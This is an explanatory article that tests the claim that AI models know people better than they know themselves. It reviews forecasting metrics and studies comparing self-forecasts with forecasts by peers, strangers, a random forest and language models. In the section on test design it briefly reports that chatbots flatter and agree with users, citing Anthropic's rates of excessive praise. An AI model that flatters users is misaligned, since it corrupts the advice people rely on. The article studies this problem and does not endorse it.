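# Testing the claim that an AI model knows a person better than they know themselves

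## What the claim says and what a test of it needs

The claim that an AI model can know a person better than they know themselves means roughly that a computer system with enough data about someone could answer questions about them more accurately than they can. Historians, technology executives and journalists have made this claim since at least the 2010s, some as a promise and others as a warning. They first made it about search engines and recommendation algorithms, and more recently about chatbots that run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

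### Where the claim comes from

The best-known form of the claim comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus*, a talk about his book of the same name, Harari (2017) described a worldview in which a company with enough computing power and data, especially from sensors on the body, could build "an algorithm that knows you better than you know yourself". His example was Amazon's Kindle, which can already record which pages a reader hurries through and where they give up. If it also had a camera that recognised facial expressions, and sensors for blood pressure and brain activity, then by the end of *War and Peace* Amazon would know the reader's personality type and could recommend what to study, whom to date or whom to vote for. Harari presented this as a possibility rather than a forecast.

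Three years later, in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, Harari (2020) gave the World Economic Forum the idea as a formula: biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to "hack" humans. One short passage of the speech groups together several quite different abilities. The system would know someone's personality type, political views, fears and hopes, it would predict their feelings and decisions, and eventually it could make the decisions for them.

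*Better than they know themselves* (Razinsky, 2023) collects many other versions of the claim. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected Google to know its users better than their partners do, and perhaps better than the users know themselves. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, thought that most people want Google to tell them what to do next. Razinsky argues that such statements are not just figures of speech, because they supply the reason for following an algorithm's recommendations, which is that the algorithm has detected something about people that they could not detect themselves.

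That reason matters more now that assistants keep records of their users. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, since updated), ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations since April 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that this pointed towards AI systems "that get to know you over your life" (Engadget, *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations*). Meta wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* of AI that "knows us deeply". Its later essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, promises each person an agent that understands their goals and works around the clock on their career, health and relationships. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes a new company, First Person Labs, that thinks models can become even more personal.

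People already ask AI assistants for help with real decisions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, and found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of them. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers, and some people asked whether to take a job or move across the world. The transcripts could not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives better evidence on this. The trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being.

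### Three readings of the claim

Suppose a person is deciding whether to take a job in another city. Their assistant has access to two years of their conversations with it, and it advises against the job. The claim that the assistant knows this person better than they know themselves could mean any of three things.

They could mean that the assistant predicts better than the person what the person will do, feel or answer. This is the prediction reading. For example, the assistant predicts that the person will take the job and leave within a year, while the person expects to stay for five. The person's statement is a self-forecast, a prediction of what they themselves will do, feel or answer, recorded before the outcome. If the person takes the job, how long they stay will show which prediction was closer.

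The insight reading concerns the person's traits, their present state and the reasons behind what they do. The assistant might say that the person wants the job mainly to escape a quarrel with their manager, even though the person talks only about the salary. Harari gives a similar example in the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*. A system monitors someone's heart, brain and blood pressure and scores their anger at 6.8 out of 10, but the person denies being angry. Waiting will not settle that dispute. If anger is a state of the body, the sensors measure it better than the person can judge it, but if it is something a person feels, the denial is also evidence. Somebody has to choose a standard before anyone can judge which is right, and that choice may determine the answer.

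On the guidance reading, the assistant identifies what is good for the person better than the person does. Its advice to turn the job down is right if doing so is the better course for them. Harari defends the idea by pointing out that people choose a course of study or a spouse and ten years later call it a stupid decision. Meta holds that there is no single objective answer to what the best life is, and that people should decide what matters in their own lives. Anyone who accepts this has to judge an agent's guidance by the standards of the person it guides, and must then say whether the person's verdict today or their verdict in ten years counts.

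Evidence for one of these readings does not support the others. If the person has already asked a model about forty flats in the new city, it could predict that they will accept the offer but be unable to explain why they want to go. It could also be right about the quarrel with the manager but wrong about what happens next, since the person's partner has a say and the employer may withdraw the offer.

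The gap between prediction and guidance is wider. People later regret many predictable choices, so a correct forecast that this person will take the job is no evidence about whether they should. Even if the model could forecast how satisfied they will be in the new city, good advice would also require a forecast of how satisfied they would have been at home, which nobody will ever observe, and a reason to treat satisfaction as what matters. Following the advice can also make a prediction untestable, because if the person stays home, nobody can check whether they would have left the new job within a year.

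Razinsky has a more basic objection: the two kinds of knowledge are not comparable. In Razinsky's view, self-understanding is a continuing effort to make sense of one's own experience, and its gaps and biases are part of what makes someone a subject. A profile built from data, however accurate, cannot be a better version of that effort. The objection has force against the more ambitious forms of the insight reading. But Razinsky accepts that algorithmic knowledge of people can outperform their own, so we can still ask the narrower question of whether the model or the person answers a given question more accurately. Someone deciding whether to follow advice about a job needs an answer to that narrower question.

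### The parts of a test

A person can feel known by an AI model without the model's knowledge having been tested. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor, describes a year-end summary in which ChatGPT picked out three themes from 909 conversations and added a picture made up of objects from the doctor's life. Blashki found the summary uncomfortably accurate and was later bothered by having accepted it without question. ChatGPT could choose what to mention after seeing the data, and the only judge of its accuracy was the person it described.

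*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant every day for five days. One group's assistant had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a survey, and a third group's had neither. The first two groups rated their assistants as more personalised than the third group did, by about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, but they felt no closer to the assistant and found it no more competent or useful. None of these ratings measures whether the assistant was right about anybody.

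A test starts with a question that the researchers fix in advance and whose answer anyone can check, such as "Will the person still hold the job twelve months after starting it?" The question "Will the move work out?" is too vague, because almost any year in a new city could be counted as a success.

The model and the person then each answer, and the researchers record both answers before the outcome. Neither should see the other's answer first. This matters especially for chatbots, which tend to agree with their users. Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of guidance conversations where the person did not push back against Claude, and in 18% of those where they did. If the person has already told the assistant that they will stay for five years, and the assistant repeats it, the researchers do not have two independent forecasts.

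The model and the person also need an equal opportunity to answer. Both should get the same question on the same scale, with comparable time and reason to try. The model has an unfair advantage if it works through two years of transcripts and gives a probability, while the person ticks "yes" or "no" in four seconds at the end of a long survey. They don't need equal information, since the model has the transcripts and the person knows things they never typed. But people should be able to think and to consult whatever they would consult before a real decision.

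A test also needs a criterion, the outcome or later verdict against which researchers score the answers. It has to be independent of both the person and the model. An employer's record of who still works there comes close. The person's own report a year later is weaker, because someone who told all their friends they would love a new city has a motive to keep saying so. A second AI model's reading of the same transcripts is also weak, because it may share the first model's mistakes. Even a plain fact about behaviour can lose its independence if the person sees the forecast. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) found in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes* that people gave away less money after seeing an AI prediction of how much they would give.

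The last part is a score, which researchers should also choose in advance because common scores can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders.

### Scoring the answers

In one example, 100 people moved to another city for a job, and 20 of them left the job within a year. The forecasters had to predict who would leave. In a second exercise, they had to predict how satisfied people would be on a scale from 1 to 10.

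| Measure | What it captures | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of answers that are right | 84 right answers about 100 people: 84% |
| Base rate | How common the outcome is in the group, known without knowing the individual | 20 of the 100 leave: 20% |
| Calibration | Whether things forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time | Of 10 people with a forecast of 70%, about 7 leave |
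| Discrimination (AUC) | How often a person who leaves had a higher forecast than a person who stays; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | The leaver has the higher forecast in 1,200 of the 1,600 possible pairs: 0.75 |
| Correlation (r) | How closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Forecasts of 6, 7 and 8 for people who report 4, 5 and 6: r = 1 |
| Variance explained (R²) | The share of the differences between people that the forecasts account for | A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or a quarter |

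An accuracy of 84% should be compared with the base rate. Somebody who has never met any of these 100 people, and who predicts "will stay" every time, is right in 80 cases. The forecaster's knowledge of the individuals has therefore added at most four correct predictions.

Forecasts can be perfect on either calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other. A forecaster who gives everyone a 20% chance of leaving has perfect calibration in this group but an area under the curve (AUC) of only 0.5, because the forecasts don't distinguish one person from another. A model that gives 95% to every person who will leave and 90% to every person who will stay has a perfect AUC of 1, but its forecasts imply that 91 of the 100 will leave, although only 20 do. If the assistant tells our job-seeker that they have a 70% chance of leaving within a year, they can take that number at face value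 only if the model is well calibrated. Discrimination measures whether the model can tell likely leavers from everyone else who moves for work.

Correlation hides a different kind of error. In the table every forecast of satisfaction is two points too high, and the correlation is still perfect. R² comes in two versions, and only one of them catches the mistake. Squaring the correlation gives 1. The other version works from the raw errors:

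R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the outcomes and their average)

For the three people in the table, this gives 1 − 12/2 = −5, far worse than the zero from predicting the group's average of 5 for all three. Squaring also shows how little a modest correlation explains, since an r of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained.

### Better on average

Harari sets a low standard for handing decisions to algorithms. Their recommendations need only be "better, on average, than human beings". A model could meet that standard and still lack much of what people know about themselves.

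Suppose a model and a person each answer 100 questions about the person's coming year, and the model gets 75 right and the person 70. Perhaps both are right on 50 questions, only the model on 25, only the person on 20, and neither on 5. The model is then more accurate overall, but it doesn't know everything the person knows, because it missed 20 questions that the person got right. The totals alone can't show this, since they would also be 75 and 70 if the model had correctly answered every question the person did. Distinguishing the two cases requires an added-information test, which checks whether one forecaster's prediction still improves accuracy once the other's is included.

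The difference matters for the job offer. If the person knows only that the model usually beats people at forecasts of this sort, they have a reason to take its advice seriously. But if they also know that their sister lives in the other city and has fallen ill, and they have never mentioned it to the assistant, the model's average performance is a poor guide to their own case.

Harari compares growing trust in such systems to the way drivers came to rely on Google Maps after ignoring its directions at a junction and getting stuck in traffic. Drivers get this feedback often and within minutes. Someone who turns down a job in another city may face a similar choice only a few times in their life, and never finds out how taking the job would have turned out.

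## People's forecasts of themselves against forecasts by models and other people

Psychologists have also compared people's self-forecasts with forecasts by fellow students, roommates and parents, and with the reports of complete strangers. These other people often matched or beat the self-forecasts in accuracy, although some knew almost nothing about the person.

### Forecasts by peers

Most people think they are more generous than their peers, which cannot be true of most people. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether the mistake lies in how people see others or in how they see themselves. They had students forecast both their own behaviour and that of their peers, and compared the forecasts with what students then did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these figures:

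| Behaviour | Self-forecast | Peers' forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

The peers' forecasts were also too high, but only by 3 to 13 percentage points, compared with 23 to 40 points for the self-forecasts.

The peers' task varied between studies. In the daffodil study, students estimated the base rate, meaning the share of other students who would buy a daffodil. In the voting study, each student gave facts about themselves, such as how interested they were in the election, and another student used those facts to forecast whether that person would vote.

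Percentages like these show a problem with calibration, but they don't measure discrimination, which is how well forecasts distinguish people who will do something from people who won't. If 83 of 100 students say they will buy a daffodil and 43 do, all 43 buyers could be among the 83, in which case the 17 who said no were all correct. The students as a group would have been far too optimistic, but their answers would still help distinguish buyers from non-buyers, which an estimate of 56% for everyone can't do.

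Dunning expected readers to raise this point and answers it with correlations. In one of the voting studies, peers received five pieces of information about how a person saw the coming election. Their forecasts of whether that person would vote correlated with the outcome at 0.48. People's forecasts of themselves correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.51, even though they knew much more about themselves than their peers did.

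*Others' predictions of your performance are usually more accurate*, a post on LessWrong, describes a study by Helzer and Dunning (2012) in which Cornell students predicted their next exam grade and an anonymous peer predicted the same grade from only the student's past score. The two sets of forecasts correlated equally well with the actual grades, but the peers' forecasts were closer because they were less optimistic. According to Dunning, the students gave too much weight to the score they were aiming for, while the peers looked at past achievement.

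The peers in these studies were better calibrated than people forecasting themselves, and about equal on discrimination. A model could also be better calibrated without knowing anything about any individual, because subtracting 25 points from every student's self-forecast would have improved the figures in the table. Beating people on discrimination is harder, but peers who know someone well can sometimes do it. Dunning cites a 1999 study by MacDonald and Ross in which roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last.

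### Why people overestimate themselves

Epley and Dunning attribute part of the error to people's unwillingness to use base rates when predicting their own behavior, though they readily use them to predict others'. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found a similar pattern with deadlines. People underestimated how long their own tasks would take but did not underestimate other people's. When they thought about their own work, they pictured a plan and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken.

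Having the relevant knowledge doesn't necessarily make people's forecasts of themselves accurate. The competitive bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they still made overconfident forecasts of their next session. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* describes a recent experiment in which participants could withdraw their money if an investment did badly. Over 20 or more rounds, they almost always made that decision correctly, yet about 60% changed how much they invested in response to a bad outcome that they would never have accepted. The researchers inferred this failure of foresight from the investments, so the same people might have answered correctly if asked directly what they would do.

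People also underestimate how much their situation affects them. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of someone who was either alone or in a group of three. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help in both situations. They expected other people's rate of helping to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in the group, and the actual rate fell from 50% to 23%. The forecasts for others were more than 20 points too high in both situations but came close to the size of the fall, which the self-forecasts missed completely.

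This optimism varies between countries. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted. A model that beats American students at forecasting their own good deeds may therefore have a smaller advantage in more collectivist countries. People's forecasts of their own good deeds are also easy to beat, since some students may have told the experimenter what sounded best.

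### A stranger's experience as a forecast

A forecast can be more accurate than a person's own without using any information about that person. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed this in 2009 with a speed-dating experiment. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students took part, and each five-minute date was with one of eight men. The abstract, quoted by Bownds (2009) in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, gives 25 forecasters. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time included his age, height, hometown and favourite film and food. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Their forecasts were off by about half as much as those of the women who saw the photograph and profile.

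In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type. Half of them read descriptions of the three possible types and forecast how they would feel about each verdict. The other half made their forecast knowing only how another student had felt after receiving the least flattering verdict. Everyone then received the least flattering verdict, and the forecasts based on another student's reaction had 63% less error. People did not expect this method to work. Even after the speed dates, 75% of the women believed that the profile would have given them the better forecast.

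The passages that Bownds quotes explain when a stranger's report should win: people's reactions have to be fairly similar, and their imagination has to be fairly poor. The first condition can be put in numbers. Suppose enjoyment of an event varies between people with a variance of σ². Somebody who takes one random stranger's rating as their own forecast will have an expected squared error of

2σ²

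because their own reaction and the stranger's both vary around the average. If they use the average rating of n strangers, the expected error falls to

σ²(1 + 1/n)

With 10 strangers this is 1.1σ². Adding more strangers brings it closer to σ², but only information about the individual can bring it below σ². The person's own imagination is the better guide whenever its squared error is smaller than the strangers'.

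Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) suggests that anyone wondering whether they would enjoy an eight-day cruise should ask somebody who has just taken one. People's reactions to a job in another city probably vary much more, since moving would affect a parent with a sick relative nearby differently from a single graduate. A stranger's report would be less useful for that decision because the variance in people's reactions (σ²) would be large.

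The speed-date result itself is also open to question, because the stranger's rating may have helped to produce the enjoyment it predicted. A reader commenting on *extreme updating the devil is in the missing*, another LessWrong post, cites research in which women's judgements of a man moved towards another woman's assessment of him. Gilbert's team gave both groups equal exposure to the rating by showing every woman both kinds of information before her date, but if the rating pulled everyone's enjoyment towards it, the women who had based their forecasts on it would still look more accurate.

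Outside an experiment, people usually know something about an event as well as how others reacted to it. In *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people without close experience of kidney disease to imagine living with it for a year. Some learned that patients rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, some read a description of the disease and its treatment, and some received both. People who saw only the patients' rating predicted they would be happiest, though below 6.5. Those who also read the description gave the rating less weight. Nobody in the study fell ill, so the researchers could judge accuracy only by comparing the predictions with the patients' rating.

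### A model against job-seekers and their caseworkers

Unlike a stranger, a statistical model can use years of records about a person. *Predicting Re-Employment* (Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared such a model with the self-forecasts of 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany. Four to six weeks after these people became unemployed, in 2012 or early 2013, an independent survey company telephoned them and asked how likely they were to get a job in the next six months, from 0 to 100%. Their caseworkers at the employment agency had separately recorded whether they expected each person to find work within six months.

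The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. The researchers trained it on the records of 29,130 people who had become unemployed a year earlier. The records covered each person's age, sex and education, their last job, and their work and benefit history over the previous seven years and over their lifetime. The researchers used employment records as the criterion.

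To compare the three forecasters, the researchers treated any probability above 50% as a prediction that the person would find a job.

| Forecaster | Share predicted to find a job | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% | 0.084 |
| Job-seekers | Almost 80% | 63.0% | 0.076 |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% | 0.036 |

Of the job-seekers, 53% found a job. Predicting a job for everybody would therefore have been 53% accurate, and even the random forest improved on that by only about 11 percentage points. It was less than two points more accurate than the job-seekers' own forecasts, and none of the differences between the three forecasters was statistically significant.

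The caseworkers predicted almost exactly the right number of successes but were the least accurate about individuals. The job-seekers were much too optimistic as a group, but they were better than the caseworkers at telling who would succeed and nearly as good as the random forest model, which had an AUC of 0.70. The job-seekers' AUC was about 0.67, calculated from the study's table of self-forecasts and outcomes.

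The comparison may have put the human forecasters at a disadvantage. The employment records did not include self-employment or jobs abroad, so a job-seeker who correctly expected to start a business would count as wrong, though van den Berg and colleagues think such cases were rare. The caseworkers could answer only yes or no, and some of their assessments were up to a year old, but using only recent assessments slightly lowered their accuracy.

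Who predicted better also varied between groups. The random forest had its greatest advantage among men, older workers and people with vocational training. Among women, younger workers and people with a more academic education, self-forecasts were about as accurate as the model's, or more accurate.

### The added-information test

The added-information test can show whether the job-seekers knew anything that the model did not. It puts both forecasts into one regression, an equation that estimates how much each of them contributes when the other is already present:

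outcome = a + b × model's forecast + c × self-forecast + error

Here the outcome is 1 if the person found a job and 0 if not. Each forecast is 1 if the forecaster expected the person to find a job and 0 if not. The coefficient c is how much more often people found a job if they expected to than if they didn't, among people with the same forecast from the model. If c is zero, the self-forecast adds nothing to the model's forecast, and the reverse is true if b, the coefficient on the model's forecast, is zero.

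Van den Berg and colleagues estimated a at 0.143, b at 0.254 and c at 0.274. Adding up the relevant numbers gives the estimated chance of finding a job for each combination of forecasts:

| | Person does not expect a job | Person expects a job |
|---|---|---|
| Model does not predict a job | 14% | 42% |
| Model predicts a job | 40% | 67% |

The two numbers in each row differ by an estimated 27 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. They would be the same if the job-seekers' own forecasts added nothing to the model's. Among job-seekers who gave the same forecast for themselves, the model's forecast makes almost as large a difference.

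The R² values show the same pattern. The random forest alone explained 8.4% of the variance in who found a job, the self-forecasts alone explained 7.6%, and the two together explained 13.0%. Each set of forecasts therefore contained a good deal of information that the other lacked.

The result also holds when the forecasts are kept as probabilities instead of being reduced to yes or no. The random forest alone explained 13.4% of the variance, and adding the self-forecasts raised this to 17.4%. In the combined regression, each extra percentage point in a person's own forecast raised their predicted chance of finding a job by about 0.4 percentage points. If two people have the same forecast from the model, but one is certain of finding a job and the other sees a 50% chance, the first person's predicted chance is about 20 points higher.

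The researchers also turned the regression into a forecasting rule, which predicts a job only if the random forest and the job-seeker both do. The caseworkers' views made no difference to the rule's predictions. Its accuracy was 66.2%, higher than any single forecaster's. But the researchers built and tested the rule on the same 1,158 people, so it might be less accurate on new ones.

R² has a related weakness, because adding another forecast to a regression, even a worthless one, cannot lower R² in the data used to fit it. A proper test has to check whether c is distinguishable from zero, and preferably whether the combined forecast does better on people whose data were not used to fit it. A small study that finds no clear effect has not shown that c is zero, because it may have had too few people to detect what they knew about themselves.

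The German job-seekers knew things that the records did not contain, which van den Berg and colleagues call private information about future events. For example, a job-seeker might have an interview next week, or plan to stay at home until a child starts school. Confidence might also lead some people to apply for more jobs, in which case the self-forecast would help to make itself come true. The regression cannot separate this effect from foreknowledge.

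More records of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The researchers tried adding monthly work histories going back as far as 25 years, with more than 1,800 variables in all, and the model improved very little. A chatbot that had helped someone prepare for interviews would have a different kind of information, so the person's own forecast might add less to the chatbot's. Only a new test with that chatbot and the people it had helped could show whether this is true.

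### Correcting an optimistic self-forecast

If people are too optimistic in a regular way, anyone who knows the pattern can correct for it. The German study makes the pattern easy to see:

| Stated chance of finding a job | Number of people | Share who found one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126 | 29% |
| 80% | 113 | 52% |
| 90% | 93 | 61% |
| 100% | 560 | 66% |

An "80%" from a job-seeker like these is therefore better read as a chance of about 52%. This correction, called recalibration, replaces a stated probability with the rate at which the event happened when other people stated the same probability. It can remove most of the optimism without making the person any better at forecasting. It also leaves discrimination unchanged, as long as higher stated probabilities still become higher corrected ones.

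Van den Berg and colleagues used a simpler correction, raising the cut-off for counting a self-forecast as a "yes" from 50% to 87% to bring the predicted number of failures closer to the actual number. On the study's table of answers, this raises the job-seekers' accuracy from 63.0% to about 64.5%. The random forest's best accuracy at any cut-off was 65.5%. The model's small lead over the raw self-forecasts therefore shrinks to about one point, though nobody knows whether the same cut-off would work for other people or in another year.

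Comparing a model's forecasts with people's uncorrected self-forecasts can make the model look more perceptive than it is. A model that has learned from thousands of outcomes how often similar people succeed has, in effect, already been corrected for optimism, while each person has only their own experience to go on. A fairer comparison would also correct the self-forecasts, using a correction fitted on a separate group of people. The added-information test partly does this already, because the regression rescales both forecasts before comparing what they contribute.

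Recalibrating people's forecasts can't distinguish between people who gave the same answer. Nearly half the job-seekers, 560 people, said they were 100% certain of finding a job, but a third of them did not find one. Recalibration changes all their answers to 66%. Telling them apart would require another source of information, such as their work records or their answers to a more careful question.

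People may be able to do some of the correction themselves. Dunning advises asking what other people would do in the same situation and treating the answer as a forecast of one's own behaviour. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) found that people considered their own lives less predictable when separate groups rated either their own lives or someone else's, but the difference disappeared when the same people judged both. This hints that the comparison helps, but the ratings measured only how predictable people thought their lives were, so the study doesn't show whether their forecasts would improve.

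### When the model hears what people say they will do

The German model had no input from the job-seekers themselves. Chatbots get their information about users largely from what those users tell them, including what they plan to do. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use such statements. In their data, 42 students at a Chinese university played a game with five AI agents, six rounds with each. In every round, the student could talk with the agent before both chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 2 points each. If only one defected, that player got 3 points and the other got none. If both defected, neither got any points.

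A student who says "I will cooperate" in this game is trying to influence the other player. Of the statements that students made about their next move, 96% promised cooperation, and students broke more than a quarter of those promises. The statements were therefore strategic rather than sincere self-forecasts, and a student who planned to defect probably knew it while promising to cooperate. The German researchers also worried about this kind of problem, and they recommend that employment agency staff not ask job-seekers about their prospects.

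Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models the record of earlier decisions, the dialogue, or both, and asked them to predict each decision. The models' average AUC was 0.80 with the decisions alone, 0.70 with the dialogue alone, and 0.79 with both, so adding the dialogue to the decisions brought no detectable gain.

This average combines two large effects in opposite directions. The researchers separately analyzed the 646 rounds in which a student had announced a decision, comparing forecasts from earlier decisions in the current game with forecasts that also used the current round's dialogue.

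| Rounds | Accuracy from decisions alone | Accuracy with dialogue added |
|---|---|---|
| Student kept their word (470) | 76% | 95% |
| Student broke their word (176) | 65% | 17% |
| All rounds with a statement (646) | 73% | 74% |

The models predicted that students would do what they said they would do. This made the forecasts more accurate for honest students and much less accurate for the others, and the two effects almost cancelled out. In another test, the researchers added a single sentence announcing a decision to rounds where the student had announced none. The models' forecasts were right 98% of the time when the sentence matched what the student went on to do, and 8% of the time when it announced the opposite.

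Ignoring the statements would also have been a mistake. When students announced a decision that they had not yet made in that game, the models gave them a 13% chance of doing what they said without the dialogue and a 69% chance with it. The students kept their word 40% of the time, although there were only 53 such rounds.

Like the students in the jigsaw experiment, the models had trouble accounting for the effect of the situation. The researchers had instructed each of the five agents to show a different personality trait. The models' predictions were almost perfectly calibrated when averaged over all the agents, but they barely distinguished between some of them. Students cooperated in 71% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 55% with the extraverted one, while the models predicted about 64% and 63%.

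All eight predictors were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 36 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might therefore predict better from the dialogue. Zhang and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted players' choices in three one-off games more accurately on average than human forecasters did. Like the eight models, GPT-5 was much less accurate when players defected. Neither result shows that a model knew the players better than they knew themselves, because that comparison requires each player's own private forecast.

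Zhang and colleagues corrected the language models' overestimates of how often students would keep their word by giving the models a list of what each student had said and then done in earlier rounds. For decisions that students had announced but not yet made in that game, the predicted chance that they would keep their word fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the students' actual rate.

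## Judgements of personality checked against recorded behaviour

A forecast of a single act, such as a vote or a resignation, can fail because of something that happened that day. Personality psychologists study longer-lasting patterns, such as how talkative or anxious someone is. In their studies, a person rates their own traits or habits, and people who know them, and sometimes a computer, rate the same things. The researchers then compare all the ratings with a separate record of the person's behaviour. These studies are closer to the insight reading of the claim than forecasting contests are, because the judge has to describe what the person is like.

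Many of these studies use the Big Five, a model that describes personality by five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings).

### Four days of sound recordings

In the older studies, whether people judged themselves better than others did depended on how their behaviour was recorded. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) describes a laboratory study in which other people's ratings correlated with observed behaviour at 0.44 on average, and self-ratings at 0.28. In another, strangers who had just met someone predicted that person's extraverted behaviour better than the person did. But people predicted everyday events in their own lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that fell flat, better than those close to them did. This test favoured them because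 they also reported, six months later, which events had happened. Observing behaviour in a laboratory avoids that problem, but people may not act there as they do at home.

Vazire and Mehl wanted an independent record that was true to daily life. They had 80 undergraduates wear a small audio recorder from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students could not tell when. Each student produced an average of 300 usable recordings, or about two and a half hours of sound. Research assistants noted what the student was doing in each recording, and the researchers calculated how often each of 20 behaviours occurred.

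Before the recording began, the students had rated how much they did each of these things compared with the average person. Up to three people who knew them well, mostly friends and parents, later rated them on the same scale. These are some of the correlations between the ratings and the recordings:

| Behaviour | Self | Friends and family combined | One friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
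| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 20 behaviours | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The students were no more accurate about their own habits than their friends and family were, and a single friend did almost as well. Vazire and Mehl asked 61 other people how accurately people judge themselves and those they know well. These respondents rated self-judgements as more accurate for every behaviour except laughing, where they saw almost no difference.

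Vazire and Mehl also tested whether each set of ratings added information to the other for each behaviour. The ratings by friends and family added information to the self-ratings for 7 of the 20 behaviours, and the self-ratings added information to the others' ratings for 7 as well. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20. Singing and listening to music were on both lists, so for these two habits each side had noticed something the other had missed. On average, adding either set of ratings to the other explained another 4% of the variance.

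The results for individual behaviours are less secure. Self-ratings and others' ratings differed significantly in accuracy on only three of the 20, again with about one expected by chance. One of the three was arguing, which occurred in 0.2% of the recordings, an average of fewer than one recording per student. Recordings from four days are also an imperfect guide to a person's habits, which limits how well any judge can score. The average correlation of 0.26, which explains about 7% of the variance, therefore probably understates what the students and the others knew.

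Other features of the study could have favoured either the students' self-ratings or the ratings by friends and relatives. The students could have acted in line with the ratings they had just given themselves. Many of the friends and relatives lived elsewhere and had no chance to see how the student was spending the summer term. But they gave their ratings after the recordings, so a friend who had spent that weekend with the student could have drawn on it. The recorder also captured only sound, so it could pick up laughter but not whether the person laughing was happy.

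### Inner states and visible traits

Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model to explain which aspects of a person are judged better by that person and which by others. In the essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Vazire argues that people should be better judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, because nobody else has direct access to them. Others should be better judges of overt behaviour, which people have trouble seeing objectively in themselves, and of very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake when they judge themselves.

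In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) collected self-ratings from 165 people and ratings of each of them by four friends and up to four strangers. She checked these ratings against how the participants behaved and performed in laboratory tasks. To measure anxiety, for example, a stern experimenter had them give a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders watched the videos for nervous hand and mouth movements.

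Self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem. The anxiety result is strong evidence that people can judge themselves better than their friends can, because anxiety was measured by behaviour that any observer could see. Friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two sets of ratings did not differ in accuracy for talkativeness and assertiveness, so friends did not have the advantage on visible traits that was predicted in the essay.

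In a piece for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that those close to a person often rated them higher than the person did. But they gave the highest ratings to the people who really were the most intelligent or attractive, while people's own ratings had "almost no relationship to reality". The friends' ratings were badly calibrated, but they distinguished well between people. In the studies of votes and good deeds, by contrast, peers usually did better mainly because they were less optimistic.

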